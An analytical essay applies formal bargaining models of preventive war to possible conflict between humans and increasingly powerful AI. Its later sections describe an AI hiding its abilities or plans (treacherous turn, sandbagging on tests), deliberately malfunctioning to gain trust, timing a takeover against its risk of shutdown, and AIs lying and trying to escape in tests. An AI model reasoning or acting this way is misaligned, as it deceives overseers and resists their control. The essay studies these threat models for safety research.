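In the general version, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake. The winner takes what is left. War is then worth *p*(1−*d*) to A and (1−*p*)(1−*d*) to B. A will accept any share of at least *p*(1−*d*), and B will let A have any share up to 1−(1−*p*)(1−*d*). If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1−*p*)(1−*d*), which must be a slip, because that is B's payoff from war and would shrink the range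 in this example to a single point.

The width of the range is always *d*, however uneven the balance of power. If A had only a 5% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.04 to 0.24. A would get little from any deal in that range, but still more than from fighting. A large gap in power is therefore not an obstacle to peace by itself, if both sides know how large it is and expect it to last.

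Fearon doubted that many wars happen because a dispute seems impossible to divide, such as which of two princes should become king. The side that gives way can receive money or concessions on another issue. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and save everything the war would destroy. But the loser might reject the result and fight anyway. Powell therefore concluded that rational sides fight either because they lack information about each other or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

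### Bluffing, and promises that nobody can enforce

If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split could give both of them that much. A smaller disagreement can also rule out a deal. When a war destroys a fifth of everything, no deal is possible if A thinks its chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher than B thinks it is. For example, if A thinks it has an 80% chance and B thinks A has a 50% chance, A will demand at least 64% of the total and B will concede at most 60%.

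Fearon argued that ignorance alone cannot explain why the sides fight, because they could tell each other what they know. But each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Proving its strength can also weaken a side. If Japan had shown Russia in 1904 how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to succeed.

The chance of a deal also depends on what the sides know about each other. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if both know the balance of power but not how much the other dislikes fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to their strength and both will accept. If they don't know the balance of power, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong to get one, unless claiming a large share carries a real risk of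 war.

Information failures give only limited support to the claim that war is most likely during a transition. A power shift makes them worse because evidence about each side's strength soon becomes outdated, but they can also occur when the balance of power is stable.

Powell thought that lack of information also couldn't explain some wars between humans. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood the enemy's strength and determination quite well. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. In cases like these, better information would not have prevented the war, and could have started it sooner.

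Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which he illustrated with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. States also have no authority above them to enforce their promises. Fearon thought this could lead to war when striking first brings a large advantage, when a concession such as high ground would make the other side stronger, or when power is shifting over time. Powell showed that the problem in all three situations is a sudden change in power. For example, a side that passes up a first strike immediately worsens its odds, because its opponent can then strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to states racing to build a superintelligence, and gives more weight to commitment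 problems.

### The condition for a preventive war

Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) describes how a declining state weighs war now against the worse position it expects later. The declining state's motive to fight is much weaker if the rising state is unlikely to overtake it. In a passage that Goldstein quotes, Levy also observed that a declining state is less likely to accept concessions if its rival will probably be able to take them back.

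Fearon built a formal argument around this last observation. Earlier accounts had usually said that a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later. Fearon argued that it attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. He thought the earlier accounts overlooked the rising state's interest in avoiding a war while it is still weak, which should make it willing to offer concessions to avoid one. His explanation for why this fails was that the rising state cannot concede enough now, and nobody can hold it to promises about how it will behave later.

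The argument can be written as a condition. Suppose the two sides divide something worth 1 every year, and each values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff this year. If *δ* is 0.9, this year and all later years together are worth 1/(1−*δ*), or 10. The declining side would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ in every later year. A war destroys a share *d* for good, and the winner keeps the rest for good. Fighting now is therefore worth

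*p*₁(1−*d*) / (1−*δ*)

to the declining side. If it waits, the most it can receive this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rising side is stronger and offers only just enough to prevent a war, which is *p*₂(1−*d*) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *δp*₂(1−*d*) / (1−*δ*).

The declining side fights if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by 1−*δ* and rearranging gives the condition for a preventive war:

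(1−*d*)(*p*₁ − *δp*₂) > 1 − *δ*.

The left-hand side of the condition measures what the declining side loses by letting its advantage pass. The right-hand side is the value of a single year, which is all the rising side can hand over before it becomes stronger. The table uses *d* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.9, so the declining side fights if the left-hand side is above 0.1.

| Chance of winning, this year → later | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can bring | Left side of the condition | Result |
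|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.10 | 5.60 | 1.72 | 0.488 | War |
| 0.70 → 0.50 | 5.60 | 4.60 | 0.200 | War |
| 0.70 → 0.65 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 0.092 | Peace |
| 0.70 → 0.70 | 5.60 | 6.04 | 0.056 | Peace |
| 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 0.008 | Peace |

If the declining side falls from 0.70 to 0.10, even a year of complete surrender by the rising side would not prevent a war. The declining side would prefer to fight even if the war destroyed four fifths of everything, because it expects to keep so little in peacetime.

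If the balance of power is constant, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the same and the condition reduces to (1−*d*)*p* > 1, which is impossible because *p* cannot exceed 1 and war destroys something. This holds whether the side is strong or weak, as the last two rows show. It is the formal basis for the claim that a settled balance is safer, although it rules out only the preventive motive for war.

The threshold depends on who makes the offers. Under the condition above, the rising side keeps everything that peace saves, so a declining side that starts with a 0.70 chance of winning fights if that chance will drop below about 0.64. In Powell's model, the declining side makes the offers and the threshold falls to about 0.39, so a drop to 0.50 no longer leads to war, though a drop to 0.10 still does. A declining side that expects to keep some influence over later negotiations therefore has less reason to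 attack.

Powell also stated a more general rule. War becomes unavoidable if what the rising side could secure by force grows, from one round to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. He had shown in 2004 that the same rule explains the outcomes in models of coups, long civil wars, and governments that deliberately make their policies hard for successors to change. The range of these settings suggests that the rule doesn't depend on anything peculiar to states, so it might also apply to an AI.

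### How quickly power shifts

In the table, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 over a year does not lead to war. The same fall over a month would, if the sides could renegotiate every month, because the rising side could then hand over only one month's worth of benefits before it became stronger. With *δ* at about 0.991 a month, the left side of the condition is 0.045 and the right side is only 0.009.

A large fall in power can also pass peacefully if it is slow enough. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning a war drops from 0.70 to 0.10 in ten yearly steps of six points. No step meets the condition for war. To keep the peace, the rising side has to concede about 99% of the benefits in the first year, but only 56% in the tenth and 8% in every year after that. The declining side foresees all of this, but it would never do better by fighting. It still ends up with no more than it would have had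 after a sudden fall. If humans were the declining side, they could lose nearly everything this way without a war.

The speed limit in this example depends on how strong the declining side still is. That side will tolerate losing about six points a year at 0.70 and about eleven at 0.30. A steady decline is therefore most likely to cause a preventive war near its beginning, when the declining side has the most to lose by waiting. This is consistent with Schub's finding that conflict was most likely while the rising state was still weak.

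Levy later gave practical reasons why speed matters, and Goldstein also quotes them. Leaders treat a fast rise as a sign that the rival will overtake them by a wide margin. They also have less time to build up their own forces, find allies or reach an understanding with the rival, so a military response looks more attractive.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a different kind of gradual shift, in which concessions change the balance of power. A state that gives up territory may be easier to attack afterwards, and its rival can then demand more. Baliga and Sjöström call this danger "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Fearon proved that rational states still never fight if a small concession always causes only a small change in power. The rising state increases its demands each time by as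 much as the other will tolerate, and the other gives way.

War becomes possible when one more concession, such as territory with a mountain pass, would cause a sudden jump in the other side's power. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can be enough if the sides care enough about the future. Powell pointed out that this is because Fearon assumed war causes a fixed loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a large jump is sure to lead to war. If that share is a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

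In Fearon's proof, the rising state grows stronger only when the other side gives something up. The proof therefore doesn't establish the broader view that Goldstein cites it to support, that rational agents can bargain their way through continuous shifts in power. A rival that is improving on its own will become stronger whether or not anyone makes a concession. The condition for preventive war covers that case, and with the numbers used here, even a smooth decline of twenty points a year from 0.70 would lead to war.

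### Agreements to limit the shift

A rising side could offer to limit its future strength. In the example where the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.10, a war now is worth only 2.4 to the rising side. If the rising side restrained its growth so that this chance fell only to about 0.64, it could avoid the war and receive about 4.4. Fearon noted that European states once did something similar. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did, which gave them less reason to attack it.

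*Political Violence at a Glance's Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that a rising state's guarantee becomes worthless once the state is dominant. A promise to limit growth could fail for the same reason as a promise of generosity. But growth takes time, so if the declining side can see its rival breaking the agreement, it can still attack before the shift is complete. An agreement to limit growth therefore depends heavily on inspection, and it is safer if the rising side gives up something it could not quickly rebuild.

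Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this idea in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where they argued that the large, fast shifts in power that endanger peace usually come from a decision to arm, above all with nuclear weapons. A state has no reason to try this if it knows its rivals would notice and attack. Preventive wars then happen mainly because rivals cannot clearly see whether a state is arming. The state may try to arm in secret, or its rivals may attack on a false suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003 if its stated fears were sincere.

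Uncertainty about the size of a shift considerably increases the danger of war. Suppose a declining side with a 0.70 chance of winning does not know whether its rival is about to overtake it. Its chance will fall to 0.10 if the rival does and stay at 0.70 otherwise. With the same values of *d* and *δ*, the declining side prefers war once it puts the probability of being overtaken above about 10%. If its estimate is correct, nearly nine in ten wars at that threshold would be fought over a shift that would not have happened. This result assumes that the declining side learns whether the shift is real only after it has become weak. If it could find out while it still had time to attack, it would have good reason to wait.

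*War Is in the Error Term* criticises the use of such models to explain individual wars. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. This is less of a problem for a claim about hazard rates, because a theory could correctly identify the more dangerous period even if it can't predict whether a war will occur in it.

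### Victories that don't last

The condition for preventive war assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the theory did not explain how fighting could solve a commitment problem without completely destroying one side. If the loser survives and begins to grow again, the winner will soon face the same choice.

A temporary victory makes preventive war much less attractive. Suppose that winning gives the declining side control for only a few years, after which the damage is repaired and it is in the weak position it would have reached anyway, while losing still leaves it with nothing. With a fall from 0.70 to 0.50, a five-year victory would be worth less than waiting, so the war in the table would not happen. With a fall from 0.70 to 0.10, the declining side would still fight for a three-year victory but not a two-year one.

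Based on these figures, repeated strikes on a rival's weapons programme don't seem worthwhile if each one starts a full war and delays the programme by only a year or two. The figures also help explain why a state might strike when it expects little retaliation, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, since it risks much less for the same delay.

### Leaders, voters and the cost of staying armed

The model treats each side as one rational actor, although many people with different interests help decide whether to go to war. Powell examined a country with two political factions and found that war can occur even when the balance of power between countries is constant.

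Suppose, for example, that a country has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. The country as a whole would accept a deal giving it 40% of the total, and its rival would concede up to 60%. But the faction in power keeps 80% of whatever the country gets, and the opposition gets the rest. If the leaders have only an even chance of staying in power in peacetime, they expect to receive half of the country's share. If victory would certainly keep them in power, they would accept peace only if the country got at least 64% of the total, which is more than the rival will concede. Both factions could gain from a peaceful deal if the opposition could promise to compensate the leaders after taking office, but the leaders could not enforce that promise.

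*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that authoritarian leaders of declining states had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is not a clear counterexample, because Iraq was never a challenger to American dominance. If the pattern holds, the same power shift could be much more dangerous when the declining state is authoritarian than when it is a democracy.

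Fearon accepted that irrational leaders and domestic politics cause wars, but argued that to judge how much they contribute, we first need to know what rational, united states would do. He also reported some evidence that leaders are not fully rational. When an opponent refuses to back down, rational leaders would sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way during a crisis, although they often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight.

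Irrationality can make preventive war either more or less likely. Leaders who refuse to believe they are in decline have no preventive motive, however fast they are losing power, but leaders who exaggerate a rival's rise may attack one that poses little danger. The condition for war depends on *p*₂, the declining side's chance of winning later, and that side acts on the value it believes *p*₂ will have.

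Keeping an opponent from attacking can also be expensive. Powell notes that when Eisenhower considered preventive war in 1953, he worried about having to remain ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union at any moment. A state that must spend heavily on deterrence every year may prefer a war that would let it stop. In the earlier example, war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the two sides together had to spend more than a fifth every year to deter each other, and the winner of a war could stop spending, no division would leave both better off than fighting. This could happen even if the balance of power were stable.

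## How the question of war was applied to AI, 2014 to 2024

### Takeover without a fight

In the best-known early account of a hostile superintelligence, humans never fight a war because they learn that they have an enemy only after they have lost. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined researchers testing an AI inside a closed computer environment. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the AI behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers release it. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

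The AI in this story need not have planned its attack from the start. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by giving useful answers and earning money. Once it is more capable, it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it. If the AI thinks of the plan before it is strong enough to carry it out, it can hide the plan until it is.

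Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, still held a similar view in 2025. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity "has essentially already lost" once it faces a hostile superintelligence. They don't expect a failed first attempt, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let humans shut it down. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* similarly concludes that humans would have almost no chance against superintelligent machines that no longer depended on them and wanted the same energy.

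If this view is right, war is unlikely at any time. Humans are in control until the turn and defeated after it, so the transition is almost instant.

### What an early AI would still need

The main reply to this view is that even a very intelligent AI needs electricity and hardware. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that the AI would soon stop working too, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

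An AI could learn to do all of this itself, but it would need practice to be sure of succeeding. Humans would probably notice an AI making chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled people to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. One reader objected that AI Impacts had listed obstacles without seriously trying to solve them from the AI's side. The criticism is fair, because an AI might, for example, stockpile chips or spare the people it needed. The argument makes it likely that an early AI would depend on humans for a while, but doesn't establish that it would do so for long. AI Impacts accepts that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since others might not care about surviving.

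Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls this kind of interval a "vulnerability window". He imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan. The plan may still require something that doesn't exist yet, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox. Producing them takes time, however intelligent the machine is, and humans can use that time to interfere.

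In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) identifies two sources of human leverage over an AI: what it would lose without human cooperation, and the damage humans could do to it. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, both shrink relative to what it can produce, though he notes that the first might last if new tasks for humans kept appearing. Even if both eventually vanish, there could be a period when an AI is already dangerous and still has something to lose by fighting, and a theory of war can apply to that period.

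### Goldstein's limit, and three tiers of power

Goldstein presents his paper as the first careful analysis of whether AI and humanity will go to war. He circulated it in 2024, and the journal *AI and Society* published the final version in July 2025. He argues that three causes of war are especially likely between humans and AIs: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on violence. He restricts the argument to AI with roughly human-level power.

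In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain this restriction by dividing AI systems into three tiers. Humans can reliably control a low-power system no matter how much its goals conflict with theirs. For example, a company can turn off GPT-4. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems, those in the transition window, fall between the two.

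The tiers measure power relative to humans, and a system's intelligence does not determine its tier. Salib and Goldstein stress that even a superintelligent AI might have only moderate power if human work were still valuable to it. On their account, humans and a superintelligence could therefore go to war, but only while the superintelligence has something to lose.

### Disagreement about who would win

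Goldstein gives seven reasons why the odds of such a war would be unusually hard to estimate. Test scores are a poor guide to the odds. The fighting might be mostly digital, over information or control of parts of the internet, and there have been few such conflicts. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on computers. Humans and AIs have no earlier wars to learn from. Researchers know little about how an AI reaches its decisions. An AI's behaviour can also change in unfamiliar situations, and it may act far faster than people can follow.

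Two sides can both find the odds of winning hard to judge and still agree on them, in which case they could make a deal. Goldstein recognises this, and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Bluffs would be harder to expose when so little is known about the AI's real strength. Humans who assume that AIs will always be docile in effect put their own chance of winning at 100%. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, they would demand at least 80% of the total, and no deal would be possible with an AI that put the human chance of winning below 75%.

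The middle of the transition is when humans and an AI can most easily disagree about who would win a war. Both sides can see who would win while humans can turn the AI off whenever they like, and again once the AI is overwhelmingly strong. But the balance of power could also settle somewhere in between, and misjudgment would then remain possible after the transition.

### Why power would keep shifting

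Goldstein expects AI's chance of winning a war to keep rising, partly because of scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in data or computing power improves a language model's accuracy by a predictable amount. Companies have a financial incentive to keep paying for these increases. Models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly, going from being unable to do a task at all to being able to do it after more training. Finally, AI systems that help improve AI could make each improvement speed up the next (recursive self-improvement).

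Scaling laws make part of the growth in AI abilities predictable, which gives humans some warning. Sudden new abilities are more dangerous, because the two sides may have no time to adjust their agreement. Goldstein cites Levy's list of sudden shifts that raised the risk of war, which includes Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. Japan attacked Russia shortly before the railway was finished, and Israel attacked Egypt a year after the arms deal.

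Researchers dispute how sudden these new abilities are. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a model gets no credit until its whole answer is correct, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. This is only partly reassuring, because some tasks that matter in a conflict are all or nothing. If escaping from its developer's computers takes ten steps, an AI remains under control until it can carry out all ten.

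### Bargains that would themselves shift power

Humans and AIs might also want to bargain over things that affect who would win a war. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes easier to defeat, and humans who allow an AI to improve itself become weaker relative to it. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where control of the high ground gives whichever side holds it a large military advantage. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a limited amount of it also allows a limited power shift.

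Goldstein's argument seems stronger for off-switches than for self-improvement. Fearon's result about small concessions suggests that humans could permit self-improvement in small steps, with an inspection after each. Goldstein himself recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. An off-switch is closer to all or nothing. Suppose humans have a 95% chance of winning with a working switch and a 60% chance without it. If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, the 35-point difference is well above the 25 points at which war becomes certain in Powell's version of the argument.

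### Missing limits on violence

Human enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do this using focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a shoreline, a border, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side stops there because it expects the other to do the same.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A focal point can raise that expectation above 50%.

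Humans and AIs would have few focal points. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might stand inside human cities, so that humans could not attack them without killing many people. Human armies usually get weaker the further they are from home, but an AI might not, so oceans might give neither side much protection. Goldstein suggests that humans create focal points deliberately, by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a particular cluster of computers.

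The lack of focal points helps explain why a war might escalate, but not why it would start. It could even discourage war, since both sides have more reason to make a deal if they expect any fighting to be total. It also isn't specific to the transition, because humans and AIs would still lack focal points afterwards unless they had developed some by then. Of Goldstein's three causes, only shifts in power should disappear once the balance settles.

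### Three stages of the decline

The condition for preventive war can show how the danger from power shifts might change as AI moves through the three tiers. With *d* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.9, as before, humans prefer war if the left side of the condition is above 0.1. The chances of winning are only illustrative.

| AI's power | Human chance of winning, this year → later | Left side of the condition | Result |
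|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.094 | No war |
| Moderate | 0.70 → 0.10 | 0.488 | War |
| High | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.066 | No war |

People who expect the risk of war to peak during the transition have a three-stage pattern in mind. At the first stage, humans lose little by waiting. At the second, they have a good chance of winning but expect to lose that chance soon. By the last, they have little left to fight for.

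A peak in the middle requires AI to gain on humans slowly at first and then suddenly. In the table, the human chance of winning falls by 60 points in the middle stage, but by only two in the first and eight in the last. If it fell by ten points every year instead, the left side would be 0.151 at the start, when humans had a 0.99 chance, and 0.128 when they had a 0.70 chance. Humans would then have reason to attack at the beginning.

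### Why humans might not act early

A more serious objection is that humans who foresaw the whole decline would act while their chance was still 0.99, rather than wait until it had fallen to 0.70. At 0.99, stopping AI might take only a new law or an order to switch off some computers.

Humans at 0.99 prefer to wait in the first row of the table, which seems to answer this objection, but that result depends on the assumption that acting would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) restates Powell's result that a preventive war can be averted only if fighting would be destructive enough for the declining side. Humans facing a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would prefer to act at once if doing so destroyed less than about 14% of what was at stake, and switching off a weak AI could destroy much less than that.

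Even if acting did destroy a fifth, humans with good foresight would not wait long. Suppose their chance had fallen to 0.97 and was about to drop to 0.70. The left side of the condition would be 0.272, well above 0.1, so they would attack just before the steep part of the decline, and the war in the middle row would never happen.

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition and keep their current terms, and they do so if they expect worse terms in the second. Both sides might have gained from continuing, but the commitment problem prevents this unless something binds the AI to later terms or the AI cares enough about humans. In this model, halting always works and never starts a fight. If the same were true in practice, the commitment problem would end AI development early instead of causing a war between humans and AI.

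The case for a peak in the middle therefore needs a reason why humans did not act earlier. One possible reason is profit. The loss from stopping AI is much larger if it includes the benefits people would give up, which could easily exceed 14% of what is at stake. Bostrom expected that, besides the companies and governments with an interest in AI, many scientists would have built their careers on it.

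AI companies have a reason to shut down an AI that is even partly misaligned. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. But the company would want that replacement, which would probably be more capable as well as better behaved, so these shutdowns might remove many dangerous systems without slowing the shift in power toward AI.

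People may also disagree about whether there is any danger. Bostrom expected critics of AI to have a long record of false alarms, while years of experience would suggest that smarter systems are safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think early incidents will rarely settle the argument. AIs have already lied and tried to escape in tests, but only some of the time and in contrived situations, and developers have an incentive to play down what they find. Each new incident seems less surprising than the one before. If a fairly weak AI caused a disaster, companies might argue that the solution is a smarter one. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could also react harshly to a disaster. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, and politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same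 way.

Humans may also fail to see that a steep decline is close. If they had a 0.97 chance of winning and expected 0.95 next year, they would wait, but their chance could then fall to 0.70 instead. With the same values of *d* and *δ*, however, they would prefer to act if they thought the probability of that sudden drop was more than about 4%. Ordinary uncertainty would therefore not be enough to explain the delay. Humans would have to be almost sure that no sudden drop was coming, or expect to lose more by acting than the example assumes.

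Rivalry between countries could delay action even by people who saw the danger clearly. A country that stopped its own AI development would bear the full burden of stopping, while AI elsewhere kept improving. Its chance of defeating a future AI would still fall, and it might also become weaker than its human rivals. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on dangerous AI might be wise if feasible, but that it faces political, geostrategic and practical barriers.

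These reasons for delay might persist into the middle stage. Profit and rivalry would probably matter more at 0.70 than at 0.97, because AI would be more useful by then. Humans would therefore attack at 0.70 only if they overlooked or tolerated the danger at 0.97, then recognised it and decided to fight soon afterwards. A failed escape by an AI, or a sudden and visible jump in its abilities, might change their minds that quickly. Without such an event, humans could keep delaying throughout the transition window and lose power without fighting.

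### Many actors, and an AI that will not bargain

The condition for preventive war treats humanity and AI each as a single player, the way much of the theory treats states. Salib and Goldstein do the same, and suggest that this may be accurate for AI, because millions of copies of one AI could act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. The first AGI might also discourage investment in others, although this seems less likely with several companies racing to build one.

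Humans are much less likely to act as a single group, and Mohseni shows that they can lose their leverage as a result. If several identical groups can supply something an AI needs, they will undercut each other, and each will end up no better off than if bargaining had failed. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can hold out for more. An AI's dependence on human power stations and factories might therefore protect only the people who own them.

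Humans need wide agreement to halt AI development everywhere, but a single government can launch an attack. Division among humans therefore makes an early, peaceful halt less likely and makes it more likely that someone will attack later.

A reader of Goldstein's online summary raised a more basic objection, that a hostile superintelligence might be no more open to bargaining than a hurricane or an asteroid. But the bargaining model doesn't require formal talks or a human-like mind. As Mohseni explains, it applies if each side can affect the other and the AI behaves as if it had preferences. Unlike a hurricane, an AI that plans ahead would take threats into account.

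The comparison is better for an AI so strong that humans can neither hurt it nor offer it anything. This matters for the last row of the table, where humans have a 0.10 chance of winning that will soon fall to 0.02. They stay at peace only if the AI gives them about 66% of that year's benefits. If it gives them nothing, they would fight despite the poor odds, because fighting is worth 0.80 to them and waiting is worth about 0.14. The AI would gain by giving them that share if a war would destroy a fifth of everything. But an AI far stronger than humans might lose almost nothing in a war, and would then have almost no reason to share. The lower risk in the last row therefore depends on the AI still having a lot to lose in a war.

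### When an AI would wait, hide or strike

The condition for preventive war covers only the humans' motive to attack, so the timing of a war also depends on when an AI would choose to fight. In Saklakov's model, an AI should either attack immediately or never attack, because nothing in the model changes over time. But during the transition an AI's odds would be improving, so it might do better to wait.

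How long an AI should wait before attempting a takeover depends heavily on its risk of shutdown. Take Saklakov's reward and discount rate, and suppose that an attempt has a 50% chance of success and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. At a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the AI does slightly better by waiting one more step even if its odds don't improve. At 10%, it should wait only if the delay would raise its chance of success to about 55%. A greater risk of shutdown can therefore lead an AI to attack earlier and with worse odds, which makes a real war more likely than a quick takeover. AI companies' habit of replacing old systems could have the same effect, since an AI that expects to be replaced within months can't wait years to grow stronger.

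Bostrom suggests that an AI could accept being shut down if it expected its programmers to give their next system a similar goal. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that convinced them they had learned something useful, so that they would trust the next system more.

An AI that wants to wait has a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni considers a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and in which such AIs are not too common. Every highly capable AI then hides its abilities if it loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain by continuing. For example, if tests expose nine out of ten attempts at hiding, hiding is still worthwhile for an AI that gives up less than a tenth of the value of continuing. This is true whether or not an AI cares about humans, so hidden abilities would not be evidence of hostile goals. Mohseni notes that researchers can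 already make language models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. He advises against deciding to halt AI based on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

If an AI hides its growing power, humans could become either less or more likely to attack it. While the hiding works, they don't see the shift in power and have no reason to start a preventive war. If it fails, they discover that the AI is stronger than they thought and has been misleading them, and they might attack it even if it had only been trying to avoid being halted.

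An AI also has reason to wait because it depends on human infrastructure. Even if it could defeat every army today, it might lose its electricity soon afterwards. If it could wait safely, it would probably do so until it could run its own power stations and chip factories, and its attack would then look much like the takeover Bostrom described. It would have reason to start a war sooner if it expected humans to shut it down, replace it or discover its real strength before then.

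## Three perceptions that could make humans readier to strike

Whether humans attack an AI depends on what they believe about it, and those beliefs may be wrong. Goldstein leaves out most of the psychology and looks for causes of war in the relative power of the two sides, because he thinks we can say little about what particular leaders will want. But psychologists and political scientists have studied how people behave towards opponents they see as less than human, as rivals who can gain only at their expense, or as about to overtake them permanently. People could come to see AI in all three ways.

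### An opponent that is not a person

Most people are reluctant to kill, and this reluctance deters war much as the expected destruction does. In the earlier example, a side whose chance of winning was about to drop from 0.70 to 0.65 kept the peace because war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Suppose half of that fifth represented the wrong of killing the enemy. A side that thought killing the enemy wronged nobody would count only the other half, and would narrowly prefer to fight. If its chance was about to drop to 0.10, it would fight whether or not it saw killing the enemy as wrong, unless its reluctance was extremely strong. In this model, moral restraint mostly matters when the decision is already close.

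People who see an AI as a mere machine might also not think of bargaining with it, because they usually repair a faulty machine or switch it off. If the AI can plan ahead and respond to offers, they might miss a deal that both sides would have preferred to war.

The evidence on moral restraint mostly concerns violence against humans. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) defined dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to recognise that someone can think, plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love and anger. They distinguished instrumental violence, which people commit to achieve another goal, from moral violence, which people commit because they think the victim deserves it.

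In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). There was no such relationship for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers (−0.01). The second experiment found the same contrast in attitudes to military drone strikes. People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but seeing less humanity in terrorists did not predict approval of strikes on them.

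Rai and colleagues then asked 363 people to imagine anonymously breaking a stranger's thumb. When the reward was $2 million, average willingness was 3.90 if the stranger was described as John, who was ambitious but insecure, and 4.64 if he was described only as "a man". When the motive was instead that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the description made almost no difference. The contrast between the two motives was only marginally significant, which weakens this evidence.

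A preventive attack on an AI would be instrumental violence, since humans would be attacking to protect their future security and the AI might have done nothing wrong. If the findings carry over, people who see the AI as mindless should find such an attack easier to support. In the last of the five experiments, however, people who imagined punishing a stranger with few human qualities for immoral behaviour came to see him as more human. An angry public that wanted to retaliate against an AI for killing people might likewise decide that it knew what it was doing.

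The decision to attack can also cause the perception. In another of the experiments, people who imagined harming a stranger for money rated him as less human than did people who had not imagined it. Officials who had already planned a strike on an AI might become surer that it had no mind.

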